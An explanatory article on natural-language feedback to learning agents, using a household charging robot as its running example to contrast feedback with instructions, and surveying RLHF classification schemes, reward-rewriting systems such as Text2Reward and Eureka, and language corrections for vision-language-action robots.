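# Natural-language feedback on agent behaviour, and how it differs from instructions

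## What is natural-language feedback on an agent's behaviour?

Natural-language feedback is language that a person produces in response to something a learning system did and that helps the system do better later. The system may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and researchers call it an agent because it takes actions that have consequences. Suppose a household robot runs low on battery and parks itself at a socket in the kitchen. Its owner wanted it in the living room and gives it feedback by saying, "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook." If the owner had told the robot beforehand to charge in the living room, that would have been an instruction, which is language that tells an agent what its task is.

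### The robot as a learning agent

The vocabulary for such a robot comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to the numerical rewards that follow. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, how full its battery is and whether anyone is in the kitchen. An action is what the robot does next. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which also uses a household robot, an action may be a motor command to a single joint or a whole move such as going to another room. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. A trajectory is the record of states and actions over one stretch of behaviour, here from the low-battery warning until the plug goes in.

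A reward function gives each action in each state a number for how good it is. Adding those numbers up along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step $h$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the kitchen socket is two steps away, the living-room socket is six, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the designer's reward function gives the robot 1 for plugging in and 0 for anything else. The kitchen trajectory then has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the living-room trajectory has $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. A robot that maximises return goes to the kitchen, which is the correct choice under the designer's reward function.

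The owner's preferences amount to a different function, perhaps 1 for plugging in at the living-room socket and 0.2 for the kitchen one. Under that function the returns are 0.53 for the living room and 0.16 for the kitchen, so the robot made a mistake. This second function is latent, meaning that nobody has written it down and the learner has to infer it from what the owner says and does.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the trajectory is the finished answer.

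### Why people teach by responding

Writing the owner's reward function into the robot works for one rule about sockets, but each exception needs another term. A guest might sleep in the living room, or the owner might stop cooking on weekdays. Metz and colleagues observe that in many real problems a valid reward function is as hard to define as the problem is to solve, and that there may be no true reward function where the judgement is a matter of taste. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further, calling it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single function. That is too strong for a charging robot, since anyone could code the rule once they had thought of it, but the owner thinks of it only after finding the robot in the way.

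The owner could also skip the function and score each action by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is usually impractical because the person would have to supply a score at least once per episode, training would stall while the agent waited, and people find it hard to score single actions consistently.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by separating the person's responses from the agent's moment-to-moment learning. The training program stores the agent's trajectories and shows some of them to a person, who may respond hours later. The program then uses the responses to train a reward model, which scores behaviour. The policy trains on those scores, which changes the agent's behaviour and produces new trajectories to ask about. One complication is that the reward model keeps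 changing while the policy trains on it, so the goal the policy is learning to meet keeps changing too. Some methods use the responses to change the policy directly, without a reward model.

### The familiar case: choosing between two behaviours

In the most common form of RLHF the person sees two trajectories, or two short clips, and picks the better one. For a language model these are two answers to the same prompt. To turn such choices into a reward function, most methods assume that the person tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher return but sometimes errs. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

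$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

If the reward model gives the living-room evening a return of 2 and the kitchen evening a return of 0, the formula predicts that the owner will choose the living room about 88 per cent of the time. With equal returns, the prediction is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so the owner's choices can show that the living room is better than the kitchen and by how much, but not whether either is good in itself.

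Comparisons are popular, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that people find them easier to give than ratings and that they suffer less from bias and inconsistency. A single score depends on the rater's unstated idea of what is normal, while a comparison shows the rater two options to judge against each other. Many systems also let the person answer that the two are equally good or that they can't be compared, and the program usually drops pairs that can't be compared.

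The drawback is that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and the two evenings differ in many ways. On the living-room evening the robot also took a longer route, arrived later and perhaps had the lights on, and the owner may have chosen it for any of these reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tien and others which found that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to crediting the reward to incidental features like these. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback", and complain that it has become so common that people use "RLHF" as if it meant only learning from preferences.

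A remark such as "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook" removes most of that ambiguity because it identifies the room and gives the reason. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes et al., 2023), which covers feedback for text-generating systems, likewise argues that scores and rankings cannot capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output. For example, the comment "Misses the ethical concerns", on a sentence about AI, identifies a problem that a star rating could not.

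Recent systems still have this problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies reward models that write an assessment of two answers before choosing the better one. If training rewards only the correct final choice, a model can be rewarded for guessing correctly after an unsound assessment, which makes the reward signal noisy. To address this, the paper also uses people's written comments and rewards the model for the steps that lead to its choice.

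### Where language sits among the kinds of feedback

For some years, each research group decided for itself what made a comment useful. *Let Me Teach You* (2023) describes this earlier work as resting on "intuitive guesses" and draws on research on human learning instead. Other researchers have tried to classify every kind of feedback, including language, in one scheme. Kaufmann and colleagues base theirs on *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface by Metz and colleagues for collecting several kinds of feedback side by side, and describe each kind by six attributes: arity, involvement, intent, explicitness, granularity (how much behaviour the feedback covers) and abstraction (whether it concerns a particular behaviour or general features of behaviours).

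Arity is the number of behaviours that the person judges together. "That was a bad place to charge" is unary, because it concerns one evening. "Tuesday was better than Monday" is binary, and a ranking of the whole week has a higher arity. Unary feedback suits detailed comment, but it includes no other behaviour to compare against, so the owner has to stay consistent from one evening to the next. Rankings provide more information but take more effort.

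Involvement is the person's part in producing the behaviour. The owner may only watch, may steer the robot to the living room by remote control as a demonstration, or may share control with it, for example by pushing it off course when it turns towards the kitchen. Watching demands the least of the owner, who needs no skill at the task, and it lets the training program choose which moments to show. Steering usually gives the learner more information per minute of the owner's time.

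Intent is what the person means to do by responding. An owner with evaluative intent judges what happened ("bad spot"). An owner with instructive intent tells the robot what it should have done ("you should have used the living-room socket"). Other researchers call this intent imperative, which is less ambiguous because an instruction in the everyday sense sets a task in advance. An owner with descriptive intent says which features are good or bad ("sockets near the cooker are a nuisance"). Kaufmann and colleagues add literal intent, for behaviour not meant to teach. An owner who carries the robot out of the kitchen to reach the fridge reveals a preference without trying to. Milli and Dragan, who introduced the distinction between literal and teaching behaviour in 2020, found that a learner that assumes literal intent can infer rewards better even when the assumption is wrong.

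Explicit feedback is communication that a person intends as feedback, while implicit feedback is a signal, such as a grimace, that comes as a side effect of something else. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to learn from.

Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback into eleven classes by these attributes. Seven of the classes, natural language among them, can each support a reward model without help from the others. Five of the seven appear here:

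| Class | Arity | Involvement | Intent | Explicitness | Granularity | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | two or more | observed | evaluative | explicit | any | any |
| Critique | one | observed | evaluative | explicit | any | any |
| Improvements (the person corrects the behaviour) | one | shared control | varies | varies | episode | particular behaviour |
| Social behaviour (facial reactions, gestures) | one | observed | literal | implicit | segment | particular behaviour |
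| Natural language | one | observed | descriptive | explicit | any | any |

In this scheme, a person gives a piece of natural-language feedback on purpose, to describe one behaviour they observed. It can cover behaviour of any length, at any level of abstraction.

The closest related term is "critique", which has two meanings. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for a direct judgement of one behaviour, often just a good or bad label. In the studies they cite, people mark single actions as good or bad, or whole attempts as successes or failures, and the learner converts the marks to numbers. In most work on language models, a critique is a written comment on what was good or bad about an output.

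In the table, critique and natural language differ only in intent. A critique, such as a thumbs-down on the kitchen evening, is evaluative, and a sentence about the kitchen is descriptive. This fits the definitions in *RLHF-Blender*, where evaluative feedback is a judgement that can be expressed as a quantity, such as a score, and descriptive feedback is a qualitative judgement about features. "The kitchen is a bad place to charge" is descriptive because it attaches a judgement to a feature, the room.

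What a learner may conclude from feedback depends a good deal on its type. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) specifies which behaviours each type applies to. A rating applies to the one trajectory the person rated. A correction applies to that trajectory with the person's change added. A description applies to every combination of state and action that has the features described. For the robot, that would include plugging in beside the cooker on any future evening.

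But Kaufmann and colleagues also write that people can use language "to suggest concrete changes", which is instructive by their own definition, and the table doesn't account for this. The label also doesn't fit the practice they report. Some learners run sentiment analysis on comments, which treats language as evaluation, and one experiment compares instructions with descriptions, both of them in words. Real comments also mix these kinds of feedback. In a 2017 dialogue experiment that Fernandes and colleagues describe, people told a question-answering system whether it was right or wrong, and sometimes also gave it the correct answer or a hint.

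Metz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating intent and wording as separate. In their scheme, an owner can praise the robot's cleaning aloud, tell it to use a different cleaner, or explain that wooden surfaces always need a special one. This seems better because intent can differ between sentences, or between parts of the same sentence. The natural-language row would be more accurate if its intent read "varies", as the row for improvements already does.

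The two schemes also differ on explicitness, and Metz and colleagues list natural language as implicit. Their verbal definition counts feedback as explicit if the person gives it deliberately, which would clearly include a spoken complaint. Under their formal definition, though, feedback is explicit if a program can use the input as it stands, like a button press, and implicit if a statistical model first has to interpret it. The disagreement is mostly about a label, but the need for interpretation is a real drawback of language. The simplest interpreter they mention is a sentiment classifier, which reduces a comment to −1, 0 or +1. It would probably reduce the owner's complaint about the kitchen to −1, losing both the room and the cooking.

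Two of their examples fit poorly with two more cells of the row. "The way you used the duster was way better compared to the previous time" compares two attempts, so its arity is two. "You should walk around it to avoid dripping water" is addressed to a robot that has just wet the carpet with its mop, but it concerns a route the robot has never taken. Metz and colleagues class the target of such a remark as hypothetical. The sentence is feedback because it responds to something the robot did, but the same words would work equally well as an instruction before the next round of mopping.

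## What makes a sentence feedback and not an instruction?

The same words can be an instruction or feedback, depending on how the sentence came about and what the learner does with it.

Kaufmann and colleagues write in their survey that much research on language in reinforcement learning trains policies to follow natural-language instructions "in a non-interactive setting". They exclude that research and cover work in which language is "used as feedback, not for task definition". This boundary combines two distinctions, between interactive and non-interactive learning and between feedback and task definition, which don't always coincide.

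### What "non-interactive" means

Kaufmann and colleagues give *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) as one of two examples of non-interactive work. Its agent receives a written instruction and earns a reward for carrying it out. The agent learns by trial and error, so it interacts with its surroundings constantly, but no person responds to its behaviour in words.

For the other example, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, trained a robot arm on recordings of earlier and often unskilled robot behaviour. Crowd workers watched the recordings and wrote a sentence for each. After training, the arm could carry out commands such as "open the right drawer". The crowd workers were describing behaviour, but they finished before the learner started, so nothing it did could change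 what they had written. "Non-interactive" thus means that the people supplying the language do not respond to what this learner does.

Interaction alone doesn't turn language into feedback. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) uses a single heading, "feedback/instruction", and divides the systems under it largely by whether a person takes part while the agent learns. In some, people write the task beforehand and don't intervene, while in others they can speak to the agent at any time. The survey also describes a robot framework by Lynch and others that lets people give commands in real time. Each command sets a task, so a person could steer the robot throughout without commenting on what it did.

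The phrase "not for task definition" seems to conflict with another part of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey. There they describe RLHF as a family of methods in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, and they cover only work where that feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. Feedback must then define the task in some sense. The two statements are compatible if an instruction sets an objective, while feedback is evidence about an objective the person already has.

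### The contrast in symbols

Call an instruction $x$. A language-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ takes the instruction as an input, alongside the state $s$, each time it chooses an action $a$. The instruction also determines the reward function, $R_x$. Training aims for a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, x)}\big[R_x(\tau)\big]$$

which is the average return over the instructions that users might give and over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces in response. The instruction appears twice, once in the policy and once in the reward. If the user replaces "open the drawer" with "close the drawer", the same movement of the arm changes from a success to a failure.

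In Nair and colleagues' version, the reward is 1 if the change from the first state to the current one completes the task, and 0 otherwise. Sentences and tasks do not map one-to-one. "Pick up the blue marker" and "grasp and lift the blue marker" describe the same task, while "pick up the marker" fits two tasks if there is also a green one.

Feedback needs a different formula, because the objective exists before anyone speaks. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, who introduced the example of the robot that charges in the wrong room, write the teacher's reward function as

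$$R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists which features are present, such as being in the kitchen, and $w$ holds the teacher's preferences as one weight per feature. The learner can't see $w$. It acts, producing $\tau$, and then receives a comment $f$ from which it updates its beliefs about $w$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(w \mid f, \tau) \propto P(f \mid w, \tau)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the robot starts out equally unsure whether its owner prefers the living room or the kitchen, and it charges in the kitchen. An owner who prefers the living room would complain 80 per cent of the time, and one who prefers the kitchen would complain 5 per cent of the time, perhaps after a bad day. A complaint therefore raises the probability that the owner prefers the living room from 0.5 to $0.8/(0.8+0.05)$, or about 0.94. It changes the robot's estimate of the owner's preferences but not the preferences themselves.

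The next evening, the robot acts on the new estimate without the comment in its input. Its performance is $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_f}[R(\tau)]$, where $\pi_f$ is the policy that learned from $f$. The comment is also not part of the reward function that measures success.

Feedback can therefore be wrong about the objective. The owner may complain in a bad mood, or the robot may misinterpret the complaint. An instruction can't be wrong about its own success condition, although it may be a poor statement of what the person wanted. A robot told to go to the living room succeeds by going there, even if the owner then trips over it. Sumers and colleagues make a similar distinction between their aim of inferring general preferences and earlier work that inferred a reward function for each command.

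In practice instructions are evidence too, since people rarely say everything they mean. Nair and colleagues assume that the learner must infer the true reward from the instruction. Their formula compares only two states, so it leaves out any task that depends on the path taken, such as "close the drawer slowly". An owner may well think of such a requirement only after seeing the agent slam the drawer.

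### Four tests

The two formulas suggest four questions to ask about a sentence.

- Does it refer to behaviour that has already happened? A comment $f$ needs a trajectory to be about, and an instruction $x$ doesn't.
- Does it define success? One way to check is to swap in a different sentence and see whether the same behaviour would then count differently.
- Does someone supply it again when the agent runs? A language-conditioned policy needs $x$ every time, whereas a learner can absorb $f$ during training and then work without it.
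- Would the person have said something else if the agent had acted differently? In symbols, this asks whether $P(f \mid w, \tau)$ varies with $\tau$.

The question about past behaviour and the question about acting differently can have different answers. Suppose a phone app sends the robot "Great job!" after every charge. The message refers to past behaviour, but the app would have sent it wherever the robot had gone and whatever the owner preferred. $P(f \mid w, \tau)$ is then the same for every $w$, so the robot's beliefs do not change.

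The table applies the questions to nine sentences. The line about scorpions is an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019). The humanoid is a simulated robot from an experiment in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), where a language model writes the reward function as code.

| Sentence and occasion | About past behaviour? | Defines success? | Supplied again at run time? | Depends on what the agent did? | Result |
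|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charge in the living room", before the robot sets off | no | yes | yes | no | instruction |
| "Great job", on finding it there | yes | no | no | yes | feedback |
| "You should have gone to the living room", on finding it in the kitchen | yes | no | no | yes | feedback |
| "Scorpions are fast", in a game manual | no | no | possibly | no | neither |
| "Never give out a private address", in a chatbot's rules | no | in part | usually | no | instruction |
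| "This gives out a private address", about one answer | yes | no | no | yes | feedback |
| "Open the right drawer", as a caption on a recording | yes | once reused as a command | yes, as a command | yes, on what the recorded robot did | both |
| "Make the humanoid run as fast as possible", to the model that writes reward code | no | yes | no | no | instruction |
| "The learned behavior now looks like duck walk", to the same model after training | yes | in part | no | yes | feedback, on balance |

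The scorpion sentence is background knowledge. It neither sets a task nor responds to anything, so some sentences are neither instructions nor feedback. The drawer caption starts as a description of what a robot did and becomes an instruction when the training program pairs it with the recording.

In the humanoid task, the sentence is plainly an instruction, yet the running policy never receives it because the language model has already turned it into reward code. A no to the run-time question therefore doesn't make a sentence feedback. The question about acting differently is a better guide, since a yes means the person was responding to the agent.

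### A command about the past

"You should have gone to the living room" looks like an instruction in the past tense. Sumers and colleagues call this kind of comment imperative feedback and describe it as "a retrospective version of a command". The robot can't carry it out because the evening is over, so it can only use the comment to work out what to do on other evenings.

The difference between feedback and an instruction matters when the situation changes. In a game that Sumers and colleagues built to study teaching, a teacher watched a learner steer a robot to one corner of the screen to collect objects. Each level had different objects. One teacher wrote "Top left would have been better". A learner that took this as an instruction would go to the top left on the next level, where the objects might be worthless. If the learner took it as feedback instead, it would look at what had been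 in the top left and infer that the teacher valued objects like those.

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, gives "you should have carried over the tens term" as its example of imperative feedback. If a pupil's next sum has no tens to carry, following the remark literally would produce a new mistake. The useful lesson is the general method, which the teacher didn't state.

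A learner that treats a remark as an instruction and one that treats it as feedback behave the same way if the next situation is identical to the last. A robot that took the remark as an instruction will go to the living room tomorrow, and so will one that inferred a preference for the living room. Repeating the same task in an experiment therefore can't distinguish the two learners.

### A written rule and one answer

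Companies often give chatbots written rules, and people or programs then judge answers against them. A rule such as "never give out a private address" is written before the chatbot answers and would be the same whatever the chatbot said, so it works like an instruction. The judgement that a particular answer breaks the rule is feedback, because it depends on what the chatbot said.

Constitutional AI is a training method of this type, in which a language model evaluates answers against written principles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that compliance with the principles then determines which answers go into the training data. The principles partly define success, and individual judgements show how they apply, for instance by deciding whether the address of a plumber who works from home is private. Feedback here is evidence about the meaning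 of principles that everyone can read, whereas feedback from the charging robot's owner is evidence about preferences that nobody has written down.

Suppose a reviewer pastes the rule, word for word, under each answer that breaks it instead of writing a judgement. The words are the same as in the rulebook, but they are feedback because the reviewer's decision to send them depends on the answer. The reviewer's silence about the answers that comply is feedback for the same reason. Language becomes feedback through the act of saying it on a particular occasion, so the table gives an occasion with every sentence.

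### Comments that rewrite the reward function

The hardest cases to classify are systems in which a person comments on a trained agent's behaviour and a language model changes the agent's reward function in response. The comment is a reaction to behaviour, but it redefines what the agent is rewarded for.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes user instruction from user feedback. In the instruction stage, a person states a goal, such as "push the chair to the marked position". GPT-4 writes a reward function in Python, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it. In the feedback stage, the person watches videos of the trained policy and says what is wrong with it. GPT-4 then rewrites the code, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy.

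One of their tasks was to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and Ant ended up on the wrong side. The user replied that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the next policy got it right. Similarly, a robot opening a cabinet may pull on the edge of the door, which could damage both the furniture and the robot. The user can then say "use the door handles". On its own, that is an ordinary instruction. It counts as feedback because the user would have had no reason to say it after seeing the robot use the handles.

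Xie and colleagues also tested whether comments could improve a policy that failed outright. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent when GPT-4 had first seen a worked example of reward code from another task. Without the example, the improvement was smaller. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, using the videos and learning curves but not the code. The result therefore shows that comments can work, but it is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

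*Eureka* uses a similar loop, except that nobody comments on the robots, which matters for how to classify it. GPT-4 receives a task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and it writes 16 candidate reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one. A fitness function, a fixed measure such as whether the robot completed the task, scores the policies. A program summarises in text how each part of the best reward function behaved during training, and GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 more candidates. This repeats for five rounds. On 29 simulated tasks, the resulting reward functions beat those of human experts 83 per cent of the time.

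In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tried using human comments to teach a humanoid to run. After each round of training, a person described what the humanoid did, replacing the automatic summary. It first moved in something like a forward squat jump, so GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The humanoid then waddled with its torso close to the ground, which the person called a duck walk. GPT-4 added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso. Next the humanoid hopped on one foot. GPT-4 corrected for that but dropped the low-torso penalty, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

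Ma and colleagues then showed videos to 20 people who had not been involved. Although the gait produced using the comments was slightly slower than the one from the original best reward function, a large majority preferred it. This test covered only one behaviour and one series of comments, so it is much weaker evidence than the results from the 29 tasks.

Kaufmann and colleagues count both *Text2Reward* and *Eureka* as learning from language feedback. They treat the Python code as a readable reward model, which people improve by commenting on the behaviour that the previous version produced. That is accurate for *Text2Reward*, but it fits only the humanoid experiment in *Eureka*, because the main results come from a loop without a person. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* also lists *Eureka* under language feedback, but its example is a pen-spinning robotic hand that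 Ma and colleagues trained against a fixed fitness function.

Tayal and colleagues, by contrast, classify both systems under task definition. Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rules for how actions change the state, and the rewards. Tayal and colleagues reason that the comments become part of the task definition because they end up in the reward function. They acknowledge an overlap with methods that use language as a training signal, since the policy trains on the generated rewards.

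A good argument for their choice is that the policy's training does not depend on whether the user specified Ant's orientation before or after seeing it on its back. If the user of *Text2Reward* had asked at the outset for Ant to lie down with its torso the right way up, GPT-4 might have written the same reward code, and the policy would then have learned in the same way.

But the user didn't specify it beforehand, and hardly anyone who wants a humanoid to run would think of ruling out a duck walk. The information came from watching the agent, which is the reason for using feedback, so Kaufmann and colleagues' placement of the comments seems better. The original task description, "make the humanoid run", belongs where Tayal and colleagues put it.

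The distinction is difficult partly because these systems contain two agents, and whether a message is feedback or an instruction can depend on which one is considered. For the humanoid's policy, "duck walk" is a comment on its behaviour that affects it only through changed rewards. For GPT-4, the same message includes a request to improve the code, which it carries out at once without any change to its weights. In the last message, the person commented on GPT-4's own work, complaining that a penalty was missing from the code.

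### How the surveys divide the field

Luketina and colleagues' 2019 survey predates systems in which people comment on a robot and a language model revises the robot's rewards. It divides the field by whether the problem requires language. In language-conditional learning, language is part of the problem, as when the agent must follow the instruction "Go to the red hat". In language-assisted learning, the agent could solve the task without language but learns faster with it, for example from a manual that explains what a key opens.

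Luketina and colleagues say that the two categories can overlap. An agent may receive step-by-step instructions for a task that already has its own reward, in which case the steps only help it learn. The distinction in effect depends on whether the language defines success, and comments on behaviour don't fit it naturally. A robot that has to discover its owner's preferences needs such comments, which makes the problem look language-conditional, but the finished policy takes no language as input.

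Tayal and colleagues sort by the time at which language takes effect and what it changes, and they arrive at three roles:

- Language can define the task. A description such as "You are in a room with two doors" sets out what the agent perceives and can do before any policy runs.
- Language can guide one attempt. "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4" changes the answer that the model is working on and leaves the model as it was.
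- Language can change the model's weights. "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case" can become training data that affects every later answer.

They use "verbal feedback" for all three, including the description of the room, so their term is much broader than Kaufmann and colleagues' term. The roles can follow one another in a single system. They give the example of a coding agent that starts from a written bug report, which defines the task. It writes a fix, runs the tests and revises the fix in response to the error messages. Its developers may later use the record of successful and failed attempts to train the model.

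All three surveys would treat "Go to the red hat" as part of the task. Kaufmann and colleagues would exclude it, Luketina and colleagues would call it language-conditional, and Tayal and colleagues would place it under their first role. The two surveys that cover judgements of two answers also agree with each other. When such a judgement trains the model, Kaufmann and colleagues call it feedback and Tayal and colleagues call it a learning signal.

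In between, the boundary is a matter of degree, and depends partly on how much of the objective the person had settled before commenting. "The Ant's torso should be top down" fills a gap in an instruction that was otherwise clear. If the user had started with "do something interesting" and then responded to whatever Ant did, the comments would have supplied nearly the whole objective. Kaufmann and colleagues allow for this by counting even a partial reward function as feedback, as long as a person offers it in response to observed behaviour "to fill holes in the initial description".

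Comments also vary in how long they stay available to the agent. "Step 3 has an error" responds to past behaviour, but the model can see the comment while it revises, so its performance on that revision is not performance with $f$ absent. A user's follow-up message in a chat works similarly. Some agents store comments and reread them on later tasks, as in Reflexion, a 2023 method that Tayal and colleagues describe. A stored comment began as feedback, but it becomes an input to the policy on every later run, just as an instruction is.

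How the agent interprets such a stored comment can greatly affect its later behaviour. Suppose the charging robot saves "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook" and rereads it every evening. If it treats this as a standing instruction, it will never charge in the kitchen again. Sumers and colleagues interpret a similar complaint, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", as a dislike of being there at the same time as the robot. A robot that learned this would still use the kitchen socket when its owner was out.

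## What does feedback "at any level of abstraction" mean?

The owner who said "Not the kitchen, I was trying to cook" was complaining about one evening, but the reason applies to every evening when someone is cooking. Kaufmann and colleagues capture this difference with abstraction, one of the attributes they use to classify feedback. Abstraction runs from the behaviour itself, as in a recording, to features of it, such as how close the robot came to someone. Granularity is a separate attribute that measures how much behaviour a comment covers, from a single step through a segment to a whole episode. A comment can combine any level of abstraction with any level of granularity.

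How abstract a comment is differs from how much behaviour it covers. The two are easy to confuse because comments on a single step tend to be concrete and comments on a whole policy tend to be general. "That third step was wrong" and "In the third step you pointed a knife at someone" both cover one step, but the second is more abstract because it names a feature that could occur on other occasions.

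Metz and colleagues extend the granularity scale to the agent's entire behaviour, for remarks such as "I have no complaints about your work". They also add a meta level to the abstraction scale, for remarks about the circumstances of the feedback. In one of their examples, an owner with poor eyesight warns the robot that small objects are hard to tell apart. The robot can't turn that into a reward, but it could give less weight to the owner's comments on small objects.

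Suppose the household robot clears the table after a dinner party, and its third step is to carry a carving knife past a guest's face. The owner could respond in any of these ways:

| Behaviour covered | About this behaviour | About general features |
|---|---|---|
| One step | "That third step was wrong." | "In the third step you pointed a knife at someone." |
| A segment | "You carried the plates out well." | "While carrying the plates, you stacked heavy dishes on thin glasses." |
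| The episode | "You did a bad job tonight." | "All evening you put speed ahead of the guests' comfort." |
| The policy | "You've got worse at this since spring." | "You take too many risks near people." |

The scales are not fully independent in the bottom row, because it is hard to criticise a whole policy usefully without saying something general. In Metz and colleagues' formal definitions, a comment on the entire behaviour and a comment on a feature can both target a set of features that belongs to no particular trajectory.

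### What narrow and broad comments leave open

If the evening had ten steps, "That third step was wrong" identifies the faulty action, while "You did a bad job tonight" could refer to any combination of one or more steps, which is $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possibilities. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which actions are to blame. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comments on single steps make this easier, but that people often find them tedious to give and have less context than when they judge a longer stretch of behaviour. They cite a 2021 compromise by Guan and others, in which people judge single steps but see a batch of steps from the same episode together.

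"That third step was wrong" may not help a robot the next evening, when the third step could be loading the dishwasher. "You take too many risks near people" still applies then, and also when the robot is vacuuming, but it doesn't specify which actions were too risky. The robot has to work out whether "near" means half a metre or two metres, and whether carrying hot soup counts as a risk.

"In the third step you pointed a knife at someone" identifies the action and gives a reason that applies to other situations, but it only helps a robot that can recognise a knife pointing at a person. Kaufmann and colleagues write more generally that feature-level information can be easier to learn from, but that useful features are hard to extract. They add that people may find it harder to make abstract judgements than to react to what they see.

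### Correcting a robot's motion, skill or plan

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and a sentence into motor commands. People can correct such a robot's motion, its choice of skill or its plan.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested corrections of motion, such as where to grasp a carrot. They collected failed attempts in simulation, and a language model that can process video wrote a correction for each. Of the 50 corrections they checked by hand, 44 matched the actual failure. They then reran each attempt with the correction added to the task instruction.

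With three general-purpose VLAs, the corrections rescued 12.8 per cent of the failures, whereas a retry with a different random seed rescued 28.2 per cent. This comparison favours the retry, because the corrected attempts kept the seed that had already failed. Inverted corrections, which gave the opposite advice, are a better comparison. They rescued 11.8 per cent, so the content of a correction made almost no difference. The corrections were new commands, and the policies largely failed to follow them.

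Park and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch in granularity. Standard robot datasets pair a whole episode with one sentence, so a policy learns to use language mainly to identify the task. When they trained VLAs on descriptions of each segment's movement, the robots moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84 per cent of episodes. The original models and controls with the same amount of training did so in about 53 per cent, where chance is 50, but task success did not consistently improve.

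Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, correct a robot without using its policy's language input. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds that correction to the policy's actions. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, its pick-and-place successes fell to 10 out of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects. One sentence for each failing run of ten trials raised both to 30 out of 30. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

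A nudge can only correct how far or how hard the robot moves. That was the problem in 22 to 23 per cent of the instructions on which two VLAs failed. The other failures involved a wrong target or an abandoned plan. Shirt folding and box stacking stayed at 0 out of 30. When Kwon and colleagues applied a nudge to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes. The sentence is feedback when the person writes it, because it responds to a failure. The robot then uses it as a standing command, replaying the same nudge on every attempt without learning anything, as Kwon and colleagues point out.

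A remark about motion can also work purely as feedback. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person might respond to a robot's path with "move farther from the stove". The learner treats this as evidence that the person's reward function favours distance from the stove, even though the remark sounds like a command.

In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), people correct the robot's choice of skill. One model takes in the camera images and the user's words and writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", for a vision-language-action model (VLA) to carry out. If the robot picks up a bowl while clearing a table and the user says "that's not trash", it puts the bowl back down. The remark is a judgement on what the robot is doing, but it acts as a new command. The user can then signal the robot to resume its earlier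 task. The correction doesn't change either model's weights, so the robot could make the same mistake with the next bowl.

Shi and colleagues trained the command-writing model partly on user remarks invented by another model. That model received images from a robot recording and the skill the robot performed next, and wrote something a user might have said beforehand. Without this training, the system ignored clarifications like the one about the bowl. With it, instruction accuracy, the share of commands that matched the user's intent and the scene, averaged over 40 per cent higher than when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the commands. The evaluator did not know which system was running.

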